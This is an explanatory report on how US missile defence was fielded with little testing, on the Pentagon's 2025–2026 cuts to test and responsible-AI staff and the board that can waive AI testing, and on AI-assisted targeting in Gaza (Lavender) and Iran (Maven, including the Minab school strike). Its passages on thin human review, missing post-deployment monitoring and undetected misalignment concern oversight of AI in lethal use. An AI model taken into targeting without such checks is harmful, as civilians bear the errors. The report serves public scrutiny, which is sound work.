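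This makes 11 successes in 20 tests, or 12 if the glancing blow counts. By 2021, before its latest success, the Missile Defense Agency had reported 12 intercepts in 19 attempts, up from 10 in 18 three years earlier. The only test in between used two interceptors against one target, so the agency seems to have counted two intercepts in one attempt.

In the most recent intercept, on 11 December 2023, soldiers destroyed an intermediate-range target with an upgraded interceptor, according to the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*. DOT&E lists only a simulated GMD intercept for fiscal 2025. Four successes in a row suggest that the repairs worked, although four tests in nine and a half years are not many.

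The tests were also easier than an attack would be. The American Physical Society's *US Missile Defense System is Unreliable Even in Idealized Testing Conditions* (2022) says that in some of them the crews knew the launch time in advance, or engineers had fixed the point of interception and programmed the interceptor with information for finding its target. Some of this is reasonable in early development, when engineers are checking whether one component works, but it tells them much less about how the system would perform in a surprise attack with decoys. The tests have become more demanding, and in March 2019 two interceptors were launched against a target representing an intercontinental missile. But DOT&E still complains that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability rather than reproduce realistic conditions.

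The United States has never fired GMD in war, so nearly all the evidence about how well it works comes from tests and simulations. Other American missile defences have intercepted Iranian missiles in recent years, and the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of those events has helped it improve its software and choose features to test. DOT&E says it cannot fully assess the wider missile defence system without a detailed digital simulation, but the agency removed funding for that simulation in fiscal 2024.

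### Was a partial shield worth having early?

In the White House's *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative* (2002), Bush called the initial capabilities of the first interceptors "modest" and presented them as a starting point. The country had no defence against a long-range missile, so an interceptor that worked half the time might save a city. It might also deter an attack, because an enemy could not be sure its missile would get through. The Pentagon could improve the interceptors later, whereas waiting for a proven system would leave the country exposed for years.

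The argument holds if interceptors fail independently. Suppose each has a 55% chance of success, the rate across the 20 tests. Four interceptors fired at one warhead would then destroy it with probability 1 − 0.45⁴, or about 96%, and the eight in place at the end of 2004 could probably have stopped two missiles. But the guidance fault affected every interceptor. If a shared fault causes all the failures, the four fail together and the chance of destroying the warhead is only 55%. Only testing can show which figure is nearer the truth, and in 2004 the agency had not yet tested the fielded design against a target, so even the 55% was a guess.

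An untested missile defence can also give false confidence to the people it protects. In 2010 a Pentagon review stated that the country was "currently protected against limited ICBM attacks". Later that year, 20 of the 30 interceptors carried a type of kill vehicle that had succeeded in two tests, and the other ten carried a type that had succeeded in none. A president who believed the review might have taken risks in a crisis that this test record did not justify.

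It is doubtful that haste even saved time. GAO warned in 2003 that nobody had shown careful development to be slower, and that with the missile threat growing, the agency "could always believe it is operating in an emergency environment". In 2014 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, said that the failures reflected "a lot of bad engineering" and blamed the rush. Kendall was criticising decisions made under an earlier administration, but the director of the agency itself agreed that the rush had cut the design cycle short.

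Still, the administration was right to worry about North Korea. In 2017 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which is sceptical of GMD, judged that North Korea was probably years away from a missile that could reach the United States. North Korea flew its first intercontinental missile that July. By then the interceptors had been in place for almost 13 years. That was long enough to test them properly, but nobody could have known in 2002 that there would be so much time.

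The decision is easiest to defend for the first eight interceptors. As Grego and colleagues point out, those gave the agency its emergency capability, and it could then have paused to test the kill vehicle. Deploying more of the same untested design added little protection if the design was faulty, and it made every later repair more expensive.

The system has since improved. In 2016 Pentagon test officials still said that GMD had not demonstrated an operationally useful capability. DOT&E now says it has demonstrated that it can defend the country against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. The United States has 44 interceptors, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength*. The improvement shows that a rushed system can eventually become useful, but not that rushing it was necessary.

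### What the Pentagon restored in 2020

The Obama administration kept the exemption it inherited, adding some advisory boards and reviews. In August 2020 Deputy Defense Secretary David Norquist approved new rules for missile defence, Inside Defense reported. An under secretary of defense, rather than the agency's director, now decides whether a major project can move to the next phase of development. The agency must also obtain independent cost estimates, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2021).

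Officials had bypassed the normal rules with a memo, but by then Congress had made the exemption harder to remove. It had barred the Pentagon from changing some of the special arrangements unless officials first consulted others in the department, reported the changes to Congress and, in general, waited 120 days.

The restoration is also incomplete. The agency still writes many of its own detailed requirements. GAO recommended that the agency compare alternatives for every major project, using requirements that military users had approved. The Pentagon revised the agency's charter in April 2025 without including this, and the recommendation was still open in June 2026. The agency is developing a new interceptor, and Defense Daily's *GAO Says NGI Plan With Overlapping Design And Production Adds Risk* (2024) reports that the agency again plans to start production before finishing the design.

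## Pentagon AI testing rules and test staff, 2025 to 2026

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office, whose directors had at times contradicted the Missile Defense Agency about its interceptors. The office was to keep 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one leader. In January 2026 Hegseth created a board that can waive the department's own rules, including rules on testing, when they slow AI adoption. He made both decisions before the war with Iran. The Pentagon has since restored some of the test posts, but in February 2026 the team that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts.

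### Counting the lost posts

The office, DOT&E, leaves most testing to the armed forces and reviews their work. Citing cost and agility, Hegseth told it to drop any function that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. The office had seven days to do so, according to War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence policy.

Accounts of the size of the cut differ. War on the Rocks puts it at roughly half the staff, but the authorised civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) fell by two-thirds:

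| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Both figures can be right. The table leaves out military staff, and Hegseth's memo let the office keep 15 of them, for a total of 46 posts, down from at least 89. The whole office therefore shrank by about half, while its civilian staff shrank by two-thirds. Comparing May 2025 with January 2026 also gives a cut of about half, because the Pentagon had restored 15 civilian posts by then.

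The cyber team has nearly all its posts back, while the land warfare team has five of its original 19. These posts are authorised but not necessarily filled, and hiring someone qualified can take months.

### The audit of June 2026

From January to June 2026, GAO examined the effects of the cut, in response to a request in a Senate report. Its auditors compared staffing data from before and after the memo and interviewed officials in the test office and the Deputy Secretary's office. They also reviewed documents from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre that gives the test office analytical support and manages its test data.

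The office's action officers each follow particular weapon programmes. After losing most of their colleagues, they told the auditors that they now had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both. DOT&E had 265 programmes on its oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025. Excluding the front office, there were 3.7 programmes for each civilian post before the cut, 7.5 just after it and 4.6 in January 2026. This measure is crude, since programmes vary widely in size and military staff may do some of the work, but it suggests that the load rose even though the list had become much shorter.

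The shorter list itself reduces oversight, because DOT&E no longer follows the programmes it removed. The staff cut may not fully explain the removals, because GAO found that several factors had contributed to the decision to remove them.

Other cuts made the remaining staff less effective. A work stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost some of the secure workspace they needed for classified programmes. GAO suggested the Pentagon might need its own test data repository so that it would not depend on a contractor's.

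GAO reports that the action officers also feared the armed forces could avoid certain operational and live-fire tests by using the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route for weapons intended to be prototyped or fielded within about five years. In a live-fire test, engineers attack a vehicle, ship or aircraft with real munitions to see how well it and its crew would survive. The fast-track route is growing, and GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee the programmes that use it. The missile defence programme showed that a weapon can spend many years in service without reaching the stage at which the law requires a full test.

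All this is evidence of reduced capacity, but it is much harder to say what harm has followed. The action officers warned that weapons with undocumented shortcomings would be more likely to reach troops. Auditors would have had little chance of finding those shortcomings a year later.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). The strategy opens by citing an executive order in which President Trump made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. It launched seven projects, from chatbots for about three million military and civilian staff to AI agents that help plan and manage battles.

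Each project has one accountable leader, who must report progress every month. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for defence contractors, the strategy also requires the department's AI office to measure how quickly each project puts AI into use. Commanders whose exercises make no meaningful use of AI could have their resources adjusted.

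Hegseth also ordered a "wartime approach" to "blockers". These include test and evaluation, authorisations to operate (which certify that a system is secure enough for a government network), and obstacles to sharing data, hiring people and signing contracts. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly to deal with them. It can waive non-statutory requirements, which are rules the department set for itself, and escalate other obstacles to the Deputy Secretary.

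In a speech at SpaceX three days later, Hegseth said that barriers in these areas were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). A programme manager who wants another month of testing may therefore now have to justify the delay by explaining why it is worth an operational risk.

The strategy also requires suppliers to be able to deliver their latest models to the department within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion when the Pentagon buys AI. Read strictly, the rule covers only what suppliers must make possible, so officials can still reject a model or test it for longer. War on the Rocks describes it as a requirement to adopt new models within 30 days, and officials under pressure to show speed may well interpret it the same way.

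Thirty days is plenty for some uses, such as drafting routine letters, where testers need to check that the model protects confidential information and does not make too many mistakes. But a model that advises on battle plans must be tested with the data, software and people it will work with, and its testers must consider how an enemy might deceive it. A model's public release does not provide the evidence these tests would, even if the developer has tested it carefully for ordinary customers.

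In the new strategy, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as using models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon had adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, during Trump's first term, and in 2021 it added six tenets that stress oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Under the new strategy, the AI office was to write benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models within 90 days, and within 180 days contracts for AI services were to permit "any lawful use".

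*Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026), a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that this departs from the department's earlier approach of checking a system throughout its life. A model can be free of usage restrictions and still be unreliable. "Any lawful use" clauses also shift responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government, which then needs staff who can manage it.

### What the board can and cannot waive

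The board cannot waive statutes, so the laws requiring operational testing of major weapons and live-fire testing of many weapons still apply. It presumably cannot override the President either, although the phrase "non-statutory requirements" would literally cover his orders.

These limits protect less AI testing than they might seem to, because the law on operational testing covers large weapon programmes, not language models that the Pentagon rents from a supplier. Department policy requires much of the testing that these models go through, so the board can waive that testing.

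Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is also non-statutory. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive already allows the Deputy Secretary to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

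The directive appears to remain the basis of policy. In October 2026, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as the department's term, in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). But the January strategy requires the AI office to align the department's AI guidance with it, and Hegseth could change the directive without a vote in Congress, though under a law passed in December 2023 the Pentagon would have to notify Congress of a change within 30 days.

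The board's independence is a bigger concern than the scope of its powers. The board belongs to the office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who has also been in charge of the department's AI office since August 2025. The same official is responsible for getting AI into use quickly, for the team that checks whether it is safe, and for the board that can waive the checks. By contrast, the FDA, which decided on the Gulf War waivers, had no stake in the war plan.

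The board can waive safety tests, but these sources don't show how often it has. Holland & Knight wrote their guide within weeks of the board's creation and could only describe its powers. War on the Rocks later credited the Pentagon with clearing away non-statutory barriers to AI over 18 months, but that broad claim could refer to hiring rules as easily as to safety tests. A documented waiver would identify the system, the test that officials skipped and the date of the decision. There is much stronger evidence of relaxation at the Pentagon in staffing than in waivers of this kind.

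### The audit of October 2026

On 14 October 2026 GAO published a second audit, this one specifically on AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the department had reported 378 uses of AI by February. GAO selected ten, each from a different service or agency, and surveyed the officials in charge. The ten included systems that recognise targets, process surveillance and help people make tactical decisions.

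Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Safety checks are meant to find risks, so it would be more worrying if the developers of a target-recognition system had found none.

Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, although the department's tenets encourage it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their managers may not have decided yet. But monitoring requires sensors, logs, reviewers and a budget, and planning for these early is far cheaper than adding them to a system already in use.

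Four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets. This did not break a binding rule, because the tenets come from a memo, and GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out that a memo is not a department instruction. Most of the projects had taken at least first steps to set up oversight and apply the tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

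The audit shows that the gap exists in important projects, but ten projects are too few to show how common it is among the other 368. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would be compatible with a true share between about 7% and 65%.

GAO found that the department's central Responsible AI Division had three employees in February 2026, although it has had authority to employ ten since 2023. This finding does not depend on the sample. According to the division chief's biography, published by the National Cryptologic Foundation, the division also leads the department's red-teaming of frontier models. The vacancies therefore affect the testing of the newest systems as well as the writing of guidelines.

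The workload is growing too. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of its models, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers on its most classified networks from one to eight in May 2026. If each released a major model every three months, a new one would arrive about every 11 days, and testers who took 30 days on each would be testing two or three at any time. Other parts of the department can help, but three people could not test these models properly and also advise every service on its AI projects.

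The division's wider plan, from 2022, had 64 efforts to put the tenets into practice. Military Times reports that 29 were unfinished as of April 2026. A council for sharing advice across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four services and agencies told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during those months.

The AI office said it was unlikely to fill the vacancies during its reorganisation under the Under Secretary. In May 2026, Andrew Mapes, then the office's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the reorganisation had been a great opportunity "to move much more quickly". He may be right about delivery, but the team that checks the office's work stayed at less than a third of its intended size during the reorganisation. The changes may not be over, as a notice in Soldier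 Systems Daily (2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Office" that supports some of the same programmes and is apparently the AI office under a new name.

### Did an emergency cause the changes?

War did not cause either of Hegseth's decisions. Both came before the Iran war, and he justified the staff cut by cost and agility.

The AI race is a weak explanation for the staff cut as well. The cut fell on the whole test office, including the people who oversee ships and aircraft, while the administration was shrinking much of the federal workforce. Losses from the Responsible AI Division fit the same pattern, as War on the Rocks attributes some of them to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. The administration would probably have cut these staff even without an AI race.

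The council's lapse fits even less well. It stopped meeting in late 2024, before Hegseth took office, and resumed under him. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. New technology had made the council more necessary while taking up the time of the people who ran it, which did not require a declared emergency.

The race is much more likely to have caused the January strategy, because Hegseth gave it as his reason. He said in the SpaceX speech that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future". But the administration had been moving in this direction since early 2025, with executive orders on AI and on faster weapons buying, and it was also removing rules in many fields where China was not a rival. The race probably explains why AI got its own board and a 30-day target, but the testing rules might have been changed even without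 it.

In the strategy, "wartime" describes a way of working, so it would not end with a particular war. The board has no expiry like that of the Gulf War waivers, which lapsed when the operation ended.

The war with Iran may still have strengthened the policy. On 5 June 2026, after the military had used AI extensively against Iran, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which called for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and, according to War on the Rocks, required the deployment of new models within a month. But the January strategy already contained both ideas, so the memorandum is weak evidence that the war changed officials' views.

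### How safe is safe enough?

In the same speech, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the Under Secretary in charge of the AI effort, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

The argument that delay can kill also applies here, because soldiers waiting for a new system must keep using an older one, or none. An enemy can start using a publicly released model the day it appears. A long approval process may also keep a worse model in service if the new one makes fewer mistakes. A single network authorisation can take 12 to 18 months, and a developer may replace the model several times in that period.

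How much testing is worthwhile depends on what the system does. Let *p* be the chance that a system has a serious flaw, *q* the chance that a test would find it, and *L* the harm the flaw would do in use. If the test delays a benefit of *b* per day for *t* days, it is worth doing when *p* × *q* × *L* is greater than *b* × *t*. For example, if the chance of a flaw is 10%, the test would find it half the time, and testing takes 60 days, the test is worth doing when the harm from the flaw would exceed the benefit of using the system for 1,200 days, or a little over three years.

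Hardly any flaw in a program that summarises travel rules is that bad, but a single mistake by one that helps choose what to bomb could be. The numbers are invented, but they show why one deadline for every kind of AI is a poor rule, and when a commander can reasonably accept less testing. If the system would save many lives each day in a battle already under way, *b* is large and waiting would lose those lives. In peacetime *b* may be close to zero for a weapon, so that is when delaying it for testing does the least harm.

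Close monitoring also reduces the potential harm from deploying early, because people can notice a flaw and switch the system off before it does as much damage. This is the best defence of the strategy, which relies on continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years". But that defence holds only if somebody collects the feedback and has the authority to act on it. The three officials' lack of knowledge about monitoring is therefore more troubling under Hegseth's approach than it would have been under the old one.

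"Imperfect alignment" also covers very different kinds of flaws. Operators can allow for a model that misreads one photograph in 20 if somebody has measured that error rate. Misalignment that tests have missed is harder to allow for, because operators do not know what it is. Lowering the threshold makes sense for measured errors, but it makes very little sense for undetected misalignment.

Some critics reject the idea that safety and speed are opposed. *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that Hegseth treats them as a zero-sum trade-off and turns oversight into a negotiable exception. Daniels told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". The Pentagon used to agree, promising in its 2022 plan for responsible AI to speed up adoption by giving people reasons to trust the technology.

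This is true up to a point. A commander who has seen a system pass a demanding test is more likely to use it, and War on the Rocks warns that troops will bypass systems they do not trust. But some tests cause significant delays, and the critics make a stronger case when they admit this. Troops can also trust a system too much, especially one that writes fluently and gives precise coordinates. In that case, skipping the test would speed up adoption and make it more dangerous.

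War on the Rocks takes a position between the two camps, and it is the most convincing of the three. It considers the removal of barriers overdue because the old practice of testing a system once and then using it for years does not suit models that change every few months. Jamison (2025), in *GAO Calls on DOW to Modernize Weapon System Testing Policies*, describes an earlier GAO audit that supports this view. GAO found that the Pentagon's policies left out methods that leading companies use to deliver complex products quickly, such as involving testers from the start, testing repeatedly during development and regularly collecting user feedback.

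But all of those methods need testers, and often take more of their time than a single test at the end. The Pentagon was moving towards these methods in its policies while cutting the staff who would have to carry them out. War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon now relies heavily on benchmarks provided by suppliers and has far too little capacity to evaluate generative AI independently. The June memorandum called for standard test methods and a reserve of outside experts, which would help, but it did not fund them or name the office responsible.

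The strategy's first results also suggest that testing was not the main obstacle to the department's use of AI. The department missed its July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. War on the Rocks points to shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data. A new engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance, and approving a computing facility for classified work can take more than two years. The board may be able to shorten some of these procedures, but it cannot end the shortage of engineers by waiving rules.

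### Congress's response

Congress has encouraged both speed and scrutiny. It wrote into law two ways to shorten network approvals. One lets an approval continue while a system changes, and the other lets one service rely on another's approval. Senate reports also included requests for both GAO audits. By June 2026 a congressional inquiry had prompted DOT&E to analyse whether it had enough staff.

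On 21 September three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote that they were increasingly worried that agencies had put rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance. Reed had raised a similar suspicion about missile defence in 2002. Don Bacon, a Republican congressman, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the department often leaves it unclear who is responsible for what.

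In October GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the responsible AI council and deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, eight days after publication. A delay that short is weak evidence of reluctance, although the AI office had already told the auditors that it did not expect to fill the posts.

GAO also urged Congress to order the Pentagon to carry out older recommendations, including one to define which organisations are responsible for what in AI. Such an order has mattered more since January 2026, because the Barrier Removal Board can waive a testing rule that the Pentagon adopts on GAO's advice, but not one that Congress puts in a statute.

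## Checks on AI-selected targets in the Gaza and Iran wars

Israeli intelligence officers say that about two weeks into the Gaza war, the army began approving AI-selected targets after reviews as short as 20 seconds. The army denies using AI to identify militants. In 2026, American forces used AI to help strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in one day, after the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%. One of those strikes destroyed a primary school, and the Pentagon has not published its findings on what part AI played.

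### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel reportedly used two main AI systems to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Gospel marks buildings and Lavender marks people, according to Common Dreams. The Conversation describes a third system, Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when someone on Lavender's list goes home, often to his family.

Most of the public evidence about Lavender comes from *Lavender* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call. All six had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets for assassination. +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* reports that Lavender ranked Gaza's entire population by how likely each person was to be a militant. In the first weeks of the war, the system marked as many as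 37,000 people.

The officers told Abraham that the army had previously used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it was right in about 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale, without having to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man, and called the human role a "rubber stamp".

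Checking a random sample was a sensible way to start. If the staff checked 300 targets, the true accuracy was probably between about 87% and 93%, which is precise enough for most purposes. But they could only compare Lavender's answers with the army's other intelligence, so if Lavender repeated a mistake in that intelligence, they would have counted it as correct. They also measured accuracy only once, and if the army later lowered the score at which Lavender marked someone, more of the people on the list would have been innocent. The army could have repeated the check every week, but according to the officers, it used the result as a reason to stop checking individual cases carefully.

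### What a reviewer can catch in 20 seconds

Suppose Lavender recommends 1,000 people as targets and is right about 90% of them, so about 100 are not militants. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each person can finish the list in about five and a half hours. If the reviewer checks only whether each target is a man, and all the real militants are men, the reviewer catches the women on the list but misses every man the software wrongly marked.

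| Women among the 100 wrongly marked | Errors caught | Errors left | Accuracy of the approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 90.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 90.9% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 94.7% |

The first two rows are probably closer to the truth, because when software looks for people who resemble militants, most of the people it wrongly flags will be men. For example, a man who had been given a militant's old phone would pass the check.

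A ten-minute review would give an analyst time to read some of the raw intelligence. Reviewing 1,000 people this way would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Reviewing all 37,000 would take 50 analysts about 15 days. Ten minutes might still be too short to catch many of the errors. But an army at war could probably have found 50 analysts, so a shortage of time does not fully explain the 20-second reviews.

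### Looser rules on civilian deaths

Some of the deaths the officers described had nothing to do with software errors. Fortune (2024) reports that in earlier conflicts the army had reserved assassinations at home for thoroughly assessed senior operatives. In Gaza it also targeted junior operatives this way. According to Nordot, the officers said the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-level Hamas member, and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander.

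Commanders set these limits as rules of engagement, and better software would not change them. If 1,000 strikes at 90% accuracy each killed the target and two bystanders, far fewer than the reported limit, the 100 mistaken strikes would kill 300 civilians and the 900 strikes on real militants would kill 1,800. Perfect software would prevent only the 300 deaths from mistaken strikes.

The looser rules probably also encouraged looser checks. Analysts can investigate a few dozen commanders by hand, but once the army decided to pursue junior militants too, it had tens of thousands of names and wanted a faster method. Abraham similarly told Democracy Now! that the AI systems caused damage in combination with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy.

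### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants and that Lavender is "simply a database", The Conversation reports. It also says that the output of such systems is only advisory and that people make the decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) notes that the military did not deny that Lavender exists.

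The dispute is therefore about what Lavender does and how carefully people review its output. A database that scores people by their resemblance to known militants would effectively be a recommendation system. The army's claim that humans decide could also be true even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on a review.

Abraham's sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check their claims without the army's review logs. He told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that some are whistleblowers, while others speak openly because they think everything the army has done in this war is justified. This second group has little reason to make the army look bad.

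If the officers are right, the war almost certainly caused the relaxation. Israeli intelligence had been interested in such systems for years, and in 2021 the commander of its Unit 8200 published a book arguing for them under a pen name. But the army, which already had the software, gave it sweeping approval only after the war began. It is less clear how long the practice of short reviews continued, because the officers' account focuses on the early stages of the war.

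### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 (Operation Epic Fury to the Pentagon). American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows intelligence, maps and information about available weapons on one screen. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models find and label objects such as vehicles in satellite and drone images, and analysts review the labels. A user can then choose a target, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, and order the strike without leaving the program. Maven also contains Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026).

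American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later said they had used Maven for "13,000 targets in 38 days". That is about 340 a day, which fits an estimate cited by Al-Monitor (2026) that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Stanley did not say that AI had picked all 13,000, and planners may have used Maven to find some targets and only to schedule aircraft for others.

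CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. War on the Rocks puts the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq invasion. The two must be using different baselines, and the smaller figure is easier to interpret because it refers to a particular campaign.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that ran the campaign, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, in a statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. His assurance fits the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but he did not say how long each decision took. The rate of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, is a poor guide to review time because planners had prepared the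 first day's targets in advance and many people could review them at once. Nobody has published a US figure for review time comparable to the 20 seconds reported from Gaza.

There is also little public evidence of testing. The latest results are from 2024, when Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. CSIS says that Maven has by all accounts improved dramatically since then, but according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon has no independent way to measure whether Maven has caught up with the analysts.

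These rates can't show how many of the 13,000 targets were mistakes, because analysts are supposed to correct the software's labels and some targets were fixed sites already listed in a database, so finding them didn't require image recognition. Accuracy also depends on what the enemy does. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

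### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 168.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. It also had a website. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database, which still listed the building as a Guard facility. Planners entered the building into Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended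 strike for the first day.

The Pentagon began a full investigation in March. Officials involved said the causes included outdated intelligence, a compressed schedule, cuts in civilian-harm staff and too much reliance on AI. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information about targets, though it isn't clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

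Both accounts could be true. Maven may have worked as its designers intended while its users relied on it for a check that it did not perform. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes former officials who say the AI systems largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Former military officials had earlier blamed humans for the strike because people had supplied Maven with old data. These statements suggest that the software did not malfunction, but they do not show that using it was safe. If analysts stop looking for old data because they think a program is doing so, using the program weakens the check even if the software works as designed.

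In September, a UN fact-finding mission reached the harsher conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because the United States had recklessly failed to verify the target. Its account also differs from the American officials'. The mission said the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, an old database entry was not the only reason for the strike. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

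There is still no published official finding that AI contributed to the error. The evidence that it did comes from anonymous officials describing a report that is not public. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven had helped select the school and whether a human had verified the target. The officials' account partly answers the first question but not the second, and it does not identify who, if anyone, looked at the recent satellite images.

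In October, Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report, but there was still no sign of publication in late November.

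### The loss of the civilian-harm teams

The Biden administration had built up the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians by mistake in August 2021. The teams map where civilians live and work, estimate who will be near a target, and suggest less risky ways to attack it. Hegseth dismantled most of them. The Los Angeles Times reports that fewer than 20 people remained across several teams, and that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one.

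No team member reviewed the Minab site, partly because of staffing and partly because officials had decided not to involve the team in planning. The review had become routine but was never mandatory, so nobody had to sign a waiver to skip it.

Over 20 eight-hour days, cutting the team from ten people to one would have reduced the time available for each of 1,000 targets from about an hour and a half to less than ten minutes. Even ten minutes might have been enough to find the school's website, but an analyst could also have found it in that time, and it is uncertain whether the team would have raised the alarm.

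Hegseth had made the staff cuts before the war, as he had at the Pentagon's test office, but the war shortened the time for checking targets. The administration demanded an overwhelming first assault, and officials said this order compressed the schedule for finalising targets. Maven made the schedule feasible by reducing much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. In a slower campaign, other people might have done some of the missing reviewers' work.

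Palantir has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Cooper told Congress that Centcom was working to improve its protection of civilians, and Centcom held a symposium on the subject in October. These steps are useful but do not make up for the loss of nine people at Centcom.

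### Automation bias

Automation bias is too much trust in a machine's recommendation. It can lead people to accept a wrong answer because a computer suggested it, or to overlook a problem because the computer did not flag it. Abraham's sources described the first mistake when they said the army treated Lavender's output "as if it were a human decision". The Centcom personnel who expected Maven to detect stale intelligence seem to have made the second mistake.

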